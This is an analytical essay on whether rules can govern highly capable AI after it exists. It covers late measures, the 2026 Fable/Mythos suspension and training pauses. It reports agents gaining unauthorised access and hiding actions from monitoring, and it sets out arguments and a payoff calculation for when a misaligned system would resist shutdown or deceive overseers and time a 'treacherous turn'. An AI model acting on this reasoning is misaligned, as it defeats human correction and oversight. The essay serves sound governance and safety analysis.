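# Whether governance of advanced AI can shape systems once they are highly capable

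## What is being asked, and why does timing matter?

The governance of advanced AI consists of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that affect how people research, build, release and use the most capable AI systems. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's literature, treats the question of when an intervention is likely to work as open, and notes that different views on such questions lead people to different strategies. One version of the question concerns highly capable systems, which match or exceed skilled people across most kinds of planning, persuasion and technical work. Can a government write useful rules for such a system after a company has built it, or would the system undermine them, so that only rules written earlier would work?

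Suppose a company finishes training a highly capable AI system, and a year later the national legislature passes a law on such systems. By then, the company has used the system internally all year, and some customers run their businesses on it. The system plans better than the officials who must enforce the law and writes better code than their engineers. What can the law still change?

A law passed after a system is built comes too late to affect how that system was designed or trained. The system already exists as a set of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy of them can run it. A legislature can still order the company to restrict, retrain or delete the system. How much the order achieves depends on how many copies exist, who holds them, and whether the system resists.

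The system's successors do not exist yet, so for them the same law is early. It can forbid their training, license it or attach conditions to it. But the existing system may help to build them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) mentions engineers at some leading companies who report that current models write most of the code for the next generation. If that speeds up the work, the law may not stay early for long.

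Governance can also act on the people and firms who run the system, since they can be fined and people can be imprisoned. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) makes the related point that AI, unlike space travel or the early internet, mostly changes activities that already fall within some country's jurisdiction. A fine or a licence condition works on a company director as well after the system exists as before, provided the director can still make the system do what the law requires. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) distinguishes a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, when nobody can. After either one, a court can still punish the director, but the punishment no longer stops the system.

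One can therefore consistently think that the law in this example is too late for the system, early enough for its successors, and about as effective as any other law at influencing the company's board. Some of the disagreement over "late" regulation probably arises because people have different targets in mind.

After-the-fact governance means rules that a government writes or first applies once the system they concern exists. Pre-emptive governance means rules in force before anyone builds a kind of system, meant to decide whether or how anyone builds it. Staged governance means rules that add conditions at fixed points as capability or deployment grows. Each point is a gate, which a developer may pass only by meeting the conditions. These terms differ from the older legal terms *ex ante* and *ex post*. Scherer uses *ex post* for legal mechanisms that intervene only after harm has occurred.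 A law introduced after a system exists but before it has hurt anyone is after-the-fact with respect to the system and *ex ante* with respect to the harm.

### What a rule can reach, from design to copying

A model passes through several stages, and a rule has different things to hold on to at each.

At the design stage, developers choose a system's objective, what data it will learn from, how far ahead it will plan, and how much it will do without asking. In principle, rules can govern all of these choices. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", systems that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them. Defining what to ban is difficult. *Architecture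 Without an Architect?* reports that the legal scholar Matthijs Maas is doubtful about bans on AI techniques, because a technique either has both good and bad uses or does not correspond neatly to any identifiable harm.

Training is easier to observe because it uses compute (computing hardware, and the operations that run on it), and operations can be counted. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that this figure is insufficient, and may even mislead, for advanced agents, and would consider how autonomously the agent operates. Still, such a threshold gives a regulator something to check before the model is complete. Scherer worried in 2016 that there would be nothing to check, because AI work needed little visible infrastructure and people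 could contribute to it from a garage or a dorm room. This does not hold for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, whose training takes large data centres. The same article also noted that big companies were buying up AI firms and suggested that development might end up with "large, highly visible corporations", which is roughly what happened.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company that built a model uses it internally, before or without releasing it publicly. Regulators have one advantage at this stage, because a single organisation holds the weights and only that organisation would need to be ordered to stop. But outsiders can see very little. Rules at this stage have to work through the company, using reporting duties, inspections, security requirements for the weights, or limits on what staff may let the model do. Rules that apply only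 when a company puts a product on the market don't cover internal deployment, and in the example above they would have missed a year of use.

A company that sells access to a model but keeps the weights can still monitor, alter or withdraw it, and a regulator can order the company to do so. Once the company publishes the weights, neither has that option. The think tank Centre for Future Generations states in *Beyond the binary* that nobody can contain such models after release, and that others can retrain or repurpose them in ways that bypass the built-in safeguards.

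Once a model is published, people copy and modify it, and the same can happen after a theft. Any rule must then apply to everyone who holds a copy, in every country where they live. A government can still punish harmful uses and impose duties on the companies that host copies or rent out the hardware to run them, but it cannot recall the model or confirm that every copy is gone.

### The Collingridge dilemma

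A regulator learns more as that sequence proceeds but has less power to act. David Collingridge described this pattern for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

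*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control, attributes the early ignorance to a young technology's lack of a settled form. The effects of the technology show only when firms turn it into products, sell them widely, and people adjust their behaviour around them. The same process causes the later loss of control, because by then groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

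Most of Collingridge's work on the dilemma concerned what to do about it, and Genus and Stirling complain, with reason, that many writers cite it as though he had proved control impossible. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. He defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if it turns out to be mistaken, and where nobody knows that cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to avoid decisions they could not take in small steps. His signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI shows at least the last three. He named competition between firms or countries as a further obstacle, because rivals tend to race along one path and stop looking at the alternatives.

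*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of experience and finds that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its stark version suggests. Rich democracies began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but the controls still caught up with the problem. Nuclear power and civil aviation were strongly controlled even though the worst accidents were poorly understood, because there were relatively few facilities or standard designs, competent organisations ran them, and almost nobody opposed strict safety in principle. In the early 1970s, biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments while they assessed the danger, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules.

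These cases give some support to the view that late rules can work, though less than they seem to. According to the article, the catch-up pattern counts as success only where nature suffers no sudden collapse or irreversible change in the meantime. The article also places AI among "weakly defined" technologies, its least manageable group, where one name covers so many activities that rules tend to hit the wrong ones. That seems right for AI as a whole but less so for frontier models, which are more like nuclear power in that a small number of companies train them in large facilities.

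### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, treats it as another description of the Collingridge dilemma, while *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as a separate difficulty that makes the dilemma worse. The second reading is better, because even a legislature that could act overnight would not know what to forbid while a technology was still new. The pacing problem is the additional delay of years between knowing what to forbid and passing the law.

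*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) attributes the gap to gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulation and slow courts, which leave some problems under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules. Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), gives the example of privacy regulations written for an earlier version of an information technology. Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. The personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

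Lags are easy to find in AI governance. The EU AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024 (Tomic and Stimac, 2025), twenty months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes two more. In it, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complains that an international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to develop. The report also describes safety research lagging behind capabilities. This lag deserves more attention from lawyers than it gets, because a statute can require a safeguard only if engineers know how to build it.

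Winter and Bullock conclude that a government that starts only when the dangers are unmistakable will probably have missed the period in which a proportionate response was possible, because hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years. Yet they also oppose strict rules now, because regulatory regimes are hard to change once a government has committed to them. Laws can become entrenched just as technologies can, which is a reason not to act early on a guess.

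### What AI adds

Collingridge's case studies included nuclear power stations, high-rise buildings and irrigation schemes. These are expensive to change, but they stay in one place, and a determined enough government can pay to close them. An AI model's weights are a file that can go from one holder to thousands in the time it takes to publish or steal it, and after that no government can recall it, however much it spends. With software, the entrenchment that Collingridge described as slow can therefore happen in a day.

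The other addition is that the regulated system may itself influence the rules. Bengio and colleagues explain how this could happen without malice. Developers give an advanced agent the goal of maximising its reward, and people keep the power to withhold that reward. An agent that plans well enough then has a strong incentive to remove those people from the process if it gets the chance, and to deceive them until then. The argument shows only that the incentive exists, so evidence is needed on whether real systems would have both the disposition and the opportunity to act on it.

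If the argument is sound, it weakens Collingridge's view that waiting at least brings knowledge. Bengio and colleagues think that tests are unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), CHAI, a research centre on AI safety, asks how anyone could find out whether a system would escape human control without giving it the chance to do so. This concern already has some support. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an expert report on general-purpose AI, says that systems can alter their behaviour according to context, which complicates safety testing. A regulator who waits for clear evidence might therefore be waiting for evidence that the system itself affects.

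Scherer observed that the problem of control makes it difficult to limit the harm from AI systems once they are built, but no harder to direct their development beforehand. People take one of three positions on timing, depending on how much they think this difference matters.

One view is that rules introduced after AI systems become highly capable can still work. Even a very capable system depends on companies, staff, data centres and electricity, all of which governments can regulate. Lawmakers who wait will also understand the technology far better.

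The second is that capable systems would defeat such rules. A system that plans and persuades better than its overseers, and has some reason to avoid correction, could hide its abilities, spread copies of itself or influence the people who enforce the law. A rule written after such a system arrived would therefore fail in the cases where it mattered most.

Third, early or staged rules can determine what companies build. If a rule keeps companies from building a system, there is no system to resist the rule. Staged rules also let a government start with light conditions and tighten them as capability grows.

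## What can governments still do once a highly capable system exists?

Governments have at least six ways to act against an AI system that already exists. They can order its developer to withdraw it, restrict its export, cut off the chips or electricity it runs on, fine the developer or ban the product, make someone pay for the harm it causes, or seize the weights. Governments already use most of these tools on other products. How well they work on an AI model depends mainly on who holds the weights and whether that holder obeys.

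### Six late measures

A government's most direct option is to order the developer to withdraw the model. This requires that the government has the legal power to give the order, that the developer is under the courts' jurisdiction, and that nobody else has a copy of the weights. If all three conditions are met, a withdrawal can take a few hours.

Export controls forbid a company to send an item abroad, or share it with foreigners at home, without a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things such a control might cover: the weights, dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model. The weights fit existing law best, but people who use a model over the internet never receive them, so a control on weights alone would affect hardly anyone except the developer's own foreign staff. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export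 controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That seems right for a file that has already spread, but too strong for a model that one company runs on servers it controls, because those servers are a chokepoint.

Governments can cut off a system's chips or power without the developer's agreement. Officials have to know which data centres run the model, and they will usually interrupt other customers' work as well. Stopping the sale of new chips takes longer to have an effect, because buyers keep the chips they have already installed. Running a copy of a model also takes far less hardware than training it did, so a measure that would certainly stop a training run could miss a small operator.

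Fines and market bans work only against companies with assets or customers in the country concerned. The EU has the most developed powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses, or that breaks the rules deliberately or through negligence, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, possibly less than a leading model earns.

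As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet used these powers to fine a provider or withdraw a model, so it is hard to say how quickly they would work. The Commission would normally ask for information and evaluate the model first, which suggests the process would take weeks or months. The powers apply to models that a provider has placed on the EU market, so a company could respond to a recall by leaving Europe and running the model elsewhere. A model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the rules.

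Liability means that courts make someone pay for harm after it happens. It works only if the victim can show what caused the harm and the defendant can pay. Court cases take years, so liability does little about a system that is causing trouble now. Its main effect is that companies expecting lawsuits take more care beforehand. That effect is weaker for the worst harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

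Finally, police can seize the weights by taking the disks that hold them. Unlike a fine, this takes the model away from someone who refuses to give it up. But the police need to know where every copy is, and finding one copy is no evidence that it is the only one.

### Where the weights are

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each measure would work in five situations. The system acts on its own initiative only in the last column.

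| Measure | One cooperative firm | One uncooperative firm | Stolen | Openly published | Copied by the system itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to withdraw | Works within hours | Needs courts and police behind it | Stops only the developer's own service | Stops only the developer's own service | Stops only the copies the developer knows about |
| Export controls | Work | Work if the penalties are severe enough | No effect on the thief | Little or no effect | No effect on the copy |
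| Cutting off chips or power | Rarely necessary | Works if officials know the data centres | Works if officials find the hardware and can reach it | Affects only large users | Works if officials find every copy |
| Fines and market bans | Work | Work if the firm has assets or customers in the country | Affect the firm that lost the weights | Affect the publisher and commercial hosts | Affect the developer and commercial hosts |
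| Liability | Pays for past harm | Pays for past harm, after a longer fight | May make the developer pay for poor security | May make the publisher or a harmful user pay | May make the developer pay |
| Seizure of weights | Unnecessary | Works if there are no hidden copies | Works if police find every copy | Impossible | Works if police find every copy, and none spreads meanwhile |

When a firm cooperates, the government can rely on its staff, who know where each model's copies are and can turn off one model without disturbing anything else. A firm that doesn't cooperate can fight a shutdown order in court, move the weights to a foreign subsidiary, or claim to comply while some copies keep running. The government is then limited to what it can do by force, and its officials need to understand the firm's systems nearly as well as the firm's engineers do.

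Once a system's weights are stolen, a government has no one it can effectively order to control the stolen copy. The government can still fine the firm that lost the weights, but the fine does not recover them, and if a foreign intelligence service took them, it will not appear in court. The government can also take physical measures against the hardware running the copy, but only if someone finds that hardware and it is in a country where the government can act.

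Governments cannot recall a model once it is published, because thousands of people may download it, most of them lawfully and for ordinary purposes. A thief, by contrast, has reasons to keep a stolen model private. Publication also ends some legal powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that US export rules exempt software that is already in wide circulation.

A system that copies itself is a different problem because no person chose to hold the copy, so governments have nobody to threaten. It might be easier to handle than publication in one respect, since there could be three copies to find rather than three thousand. But unlike a downloaded file, a running system might move while the police look for it.

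Any response to stolen or self-copied weights therefore depends on someone noticing them. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether people outside AI companies could use open sources and the methods of cyber-threat analysts to detect a system operating beyond human control. They interviewed 14 practitioners and listed 12 traces that such a system might leave. Some are easy to collect, such as the conversation logs that users post online, which can show a model deceiving them or ignoring instructions. Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable place to look is network traffic to the companies that run AI models for others, because a handful of cloud providers handle most frontier-level reasoning.

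The paper concludes that outside detection is partly feasible and worth building now. For runaway copies, however, it rates the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections or replication as low, and as high only if regulators can demand data that companies do not publish. Traffic to cloud providers would also reveal little about a system running from its own copy of the weights on private hardware, and the paper acknowledges that outsiders see less as systems move from the cloud to local machines. Nobody has tested the methods on a real runaway copy, because nobody had confirmed one by June 2026.

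Bollinger and colleagues prioritize a less dramatic possibility, in which an institution legitimately deploys an agent that gradually goes beyond what its operators think it is doing. Procurement records and regulatory filings could help in that case. It is also the better case for a government, because the weights may never have left the developer, and most of the measures in the first column are still available once someone notices.

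### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The main test so far of measures taken after a highly capable system exists came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers, and it did so within hours.

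The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave that risk as his reason and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 Act's power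 to impose interim controls before.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the danger was. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government's case is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and had not gone through interagency review because the law did not require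 it (S&P Global, 2026).

The order ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July, so the suspension lasted 19 days for most users.

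In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and compute for testing them. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A letter that came three days after launch therefore changed both the safeguards on an existing system and some of the conditions for releasing its successors.

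The government's legal power seems to have mattered. An administration official said that the government first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before launch, so it is unclear what happened before the order. But on the official's account, Anthropic turned down the request and then obeyed the order within hours, while saying publicly that the order was wrong.

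This was an easy case in some respects. Few customers can have come to depend on the model after three days, and withdrawing it after a year would have disrupted their work much more. The order also concerned access to the models, and Anthropic kept the weights throughout. Its American staff could apparently have gone on using the models internally.

The legal basis might not survive a court challenge either. Mayer Brown points out that the export bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly have been necessary if the power already existed. The government might argue that access amounts to handing over the technology, because rivals can train their own model on the answers they get from Anthropic's. The Harvard Law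 Review essay finds this argument weak, because the regulations do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as an export, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls. An uncooperative developer would probably have sued on the first day and asked the court to let the model keep running.

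### How much time a withdrawal buys

Even a fully successful withdrawal removes only one model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a government withdraws the leading closed model on the day of its launch and does nothing else, people can expect to download a similarly capable model about four months later, and no government can withdraw that one. If the closed model has already been on sale for two months, the gap is only about two months.

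Rival closed models may arrive even sooner. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These are upper limits, so they are compatible with Epoch's estimate. For the specific behaviour that led to the June order, the time gained may have been zero, if Anthropic is right that other available models could do the same.

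The four-month figure is for general capability, and the gap could be wider or narrower for a particular dangerous skill. A four-month delay is also useful if somebody acts during it. The official who spoke to Axios thought the government might need a few weeks to harden its own security, and sensibly wanted the model locked down until then. A delay of years would require governments to restrict open releases too, and to get other countries to do the same.

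### The developers' own pauses

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work after their agents gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during testing. OpenAI first halted the riskier uses of frontier models in its research clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it made the announcement, and it restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

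OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and its own tests briefly. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Reuters reported that the outside evaluations and most of the training had resumed by 31 August, although some high-risk environments were still paused, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay and wrote that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic has moved the start of training for its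 next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

OpenAI's pauses are over, Anthropic's summer pauses had mostly ended by the start of September, and a new one is under way. No regulator ordered any of them, but they bear on what a regulator could order because they show that a company can stop a large training run, hold it for weeks and start it again. The companies are reluctant to pause for long because they could fall behind competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the field needs tools for coordinating the pace across companies and countries. An order that applied to every domestic developer at once would remove the worry about domestic competitors,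 but not about foreign ones.

OpenAI also describes what stopping a system involves. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to larger systems for investigation. The most serious alerts go to staff, whom the company expects to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers. A government that wanted to enforce a pause would have to rely on arrangements like these or build its own.

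### Systems that do not resist

Anthropic turned off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it stayed off until July. Nobody has reported that either system did anything to stay online. The difficulties in June were the usual ones of regulating a company: doubtful legal authority, disputed evidence and a firm that disagreed. Anthropic claims that only the most skilled human experts are better than Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Great capability, at least in one field, therefore does not prevent a late order from working when a single firm holds the weights, the firm obeys, and the system does not interfere.

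A successful shutdown is weak evidence that later shutdowns will work. Operators can turn off a system that has no tendency to resist, but they can also turn off one that would resist if it were able to, or one that plans well enough to wait for a better opportunity. One would expect the events of June in all three cases, so they do little to show which is true.

The training pauses come a little closer to a real test, because some of the agents had already got out of their test environments and the companies could still stop them. But the companies first had to see what the agents were doing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitoring. OpenAI says it has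 patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. However, ANI quotes the company as saying that its own tests found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while concealing their activity.

Almost every measure in the table depends on people knowing where the system is running and what it is doing. In June, Anthropic's staff knew both. If a system could mislead a firm's staff, a withdrawal order could appear to succeed, even with the firm's cooperation, while a copy kept running elsewhere. The government would then have no reason to look for the copy.

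## Why might a highly capable system undermine the rules?

The main argument against relying on late rules is that a sufficiently capable system would have both a reason to mislead its overseers and the ability to do it. The argument has four premises:

1. The system pursues goals that reach far into the future.
2. The system would achieve less of most such goals if people stopped or altered it.
3. The system can foresee how people would enforce a rule against it.
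4. The system can act on that foresight better than people can respond.

If all four premises hold, a highly capable system has a reason to defeat any rule that threatens to stop or alter it, and a good chance of succeeding. The system need not be conscious, hate anyone or value survival for its own sake. But the conclusion depends on every premise, and some are much better supported than others.

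### Why most goals give a reason to resist

The reasoning behind the second premise comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he illustrated self-protection with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on, even though nobody programmed it to value survival. It also has a reason to resist engineers who want it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

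The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes two general claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence alone will not make a system respect the law. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and keeping one's current final goals, are useful for a wide range of final goals.

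Bostrom considers preserving an agent's goals more fundamental than its survival, especially if the agent is software that can copy itself. A system with copies elsewhere may therefore lose little when police switch off one server, but it would lose a great deal if a court ordered the company to retrain every copy, because retraining could change its goals. Bostrom allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might choose to make honouring its commitments one of its final goals if others could verify the change and would then make deals with it.

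*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to state exactly when a human power to override a system is a disadvantage to that system. Three conditions must all hold: the system treats its goal as settled, the goal does not depend on the existence and welfare of the people who hold the override, and the system expects an override to bring no useful correction. The paper adds that a system whose goal is human welfare would have no reason to remove people, but could still have a reason to make them less likely to use the override, since this harms nobody. In the extreme case, people would keep the legal power to stop the system but never be able to use it.

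A system could largely undermine the rules without disobeying anyone. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), which defines control mathematically, points out that an agent that obeys every shutdown request can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a sensible person won't ask it to shut down if that would do serious damage. This is the entrenchment Collingridge described, except that the technology would help bring it about.

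The second premise is mostly conceptual because it can be derived from assumptions about goals and rational choice, but people dispute how much follows from them. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a superintelligent agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He finds that even randomly chosen desires would bias a rational agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has. Such a bias is much weaker than a goal that nearly every agent shares. Developers also don't pick goals at random, and some goals give a system very little reason to resist shutdown, as when its only aim is to finish a report by five o'clock and the shutdown is at six.

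### The treacherous turn and the testing problem

The third premise is empirical and probably the easiest to satisfy. Legislatures publish laws, regulators publish procedures, and researchers publish their methods for testing AI systems. A model trained on this material already contains a lot of information about enforcement, although it may lack current details, such as which server its overseers are monitoring.

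Once a system can foresee enforcement, its good behaviour becomes much harder to interpret. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak, to avoid being corrected by people, and turns against them when it is strong enough to succeed. Its goals do not change, but an overseer who watched only its behaviour before the turn would have seen a long and improving safety record.

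Bengio and colleagues doubt that tests can settle whether an advanced planning agent is safe. Michael Cohen, the first author of their article, explained the difficulty in a 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy. Researchers could put an agent in a simulated environment where escape looks possible, and shut it down if it tries to escape. Cohen expects this to work for a while, but an agent that recognises the test, and knows that only agents that pass get deployed, has a strong reason to pass. Researchers might spend years and publish hundreds of papers showing that the method catches bad agents. Cohen argues that if none of those agents could recognise a test, we would learn nothing from the papers about the first agent that could.

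If an agent can recognise a test and behave well just to pass it, a pass means little. A failure still means a lot, since an agent that misbehaves in a test has shown that something is wrong with it. This argument also concerns tests of behaviour, whereas some monitoring now inspects a model's internal activity. Whether that would catch an agent that knew about the monitoring is a separate empirical question. The agent also has to be able to distinguish tests from real situations. If it can't, it has to behave well in every situation that might be a test, which could include most of its work.

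### When would defiance pay?

A simple calculation shows what rules can do about a misaligned system that reasons in this way. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that the system can comply with a rule and get a value of C by its own lights. If it defies the rule, it gets S if it succeeds and F if it fails. With a chance of success p, defiance is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average, so the system does better by defying the rule when

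p > (C − F) / (S − F).

| Situation | C | S | F | Chance of success above which defiance pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Failure costs more | 40 | 100 | −50 | 0.6 |
| Compliance brings more | 70 | 100 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Success brings less | 40 | 80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complying means losing everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Rules can change each of the four quantities. A government can make failure worse for a system by ensuring that it loses its resources or its goals if caught. It could raise the value of compliance, which some scholars propose doing by giving AI systems rights and allowing them to trade. It can make success less valuable by making it hard for a runaway system to rent hardware, hold money or sign contracts. Monitoring, secure data centres and narrow permissions reduce the chance of success.

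Fake opportunities to escape also reduce a system's chance of success. Suppose a system would succeed in 60% of real escape attempts, but half of the opportunities it sees are traps it can't distinguish from real ones. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of success. This is below the 40% limit in the starting case, so the system does better by complying.

Greater capability mainly raises a system's chance of successfully defying the rules, even if the rules stay the same. In the starting case, a system with a 30% chance of success complies. A successor with the same goals and a 50% chance defies the same rule under the same penalties. To keep deterring more capable systems, the government would have to keep improving its security or changing the stakes. The stakes can't rise indefinitely, because there is probably a limit to how much a court can take from an AI system.

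The last row of the table matters most for late rules. The typical emergency order is to delete or retrain the system, and if the system cares only about its present goals, obeying may leave it with nothing it values. Complying is then no better for the system than resisting and failing, so any chance of resisting successfully is worth taking, and the threat of punishment would not deter it. A milder order, such as one that restricts only some uses, would give the system less reason to resist, but it would also leave a misaligned system in operation.

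The calculation also shows why a treacherous turn might come late. In the starting case, a system with a 50% chance of success would get 50 from defiance and only 40 from compliance. But if it expects a 90% chance next year, it does better by waiting. The main risk of waiting is that the developer replaces the system first. If replacement is worth nothing to the system, waiting beats acting now as long as the probability of replacement is below about 44%. Frequent replacement therefore pushes a misaligned system towards acting early, when it is more likely to fail and developers are more likely to notice. But it also reduces what the system can expect from complying, which makes defiance relatively more attractive.

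All this assumes that the system accurately estimates its chances of defying its overseers successfully and acts on that estimate. A system that overestimated its chances might defy them early and fail, which would be a useful warning if the overseers noticed. But the first misaligned system may not make that mistake.

### Can people respond well enough?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that human intervention can keep a system safe only if people have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity. An organisation can keep the legal authority to shut a system down but lose the practical means if it has no acceptable way to keep essential services running without that system.

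*Control Inversion* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, makes the most sweeping case that people would lose control of highly capable AI. Aguirre defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He then gives three arguments that people could not have this control over a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

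He argues first that control is a contest between the controllers and a system that is faster and more strategic than they are. He expects the controllers to lose, no matter what restrictions they start with. This argument holds only if the system has a reason to resist.

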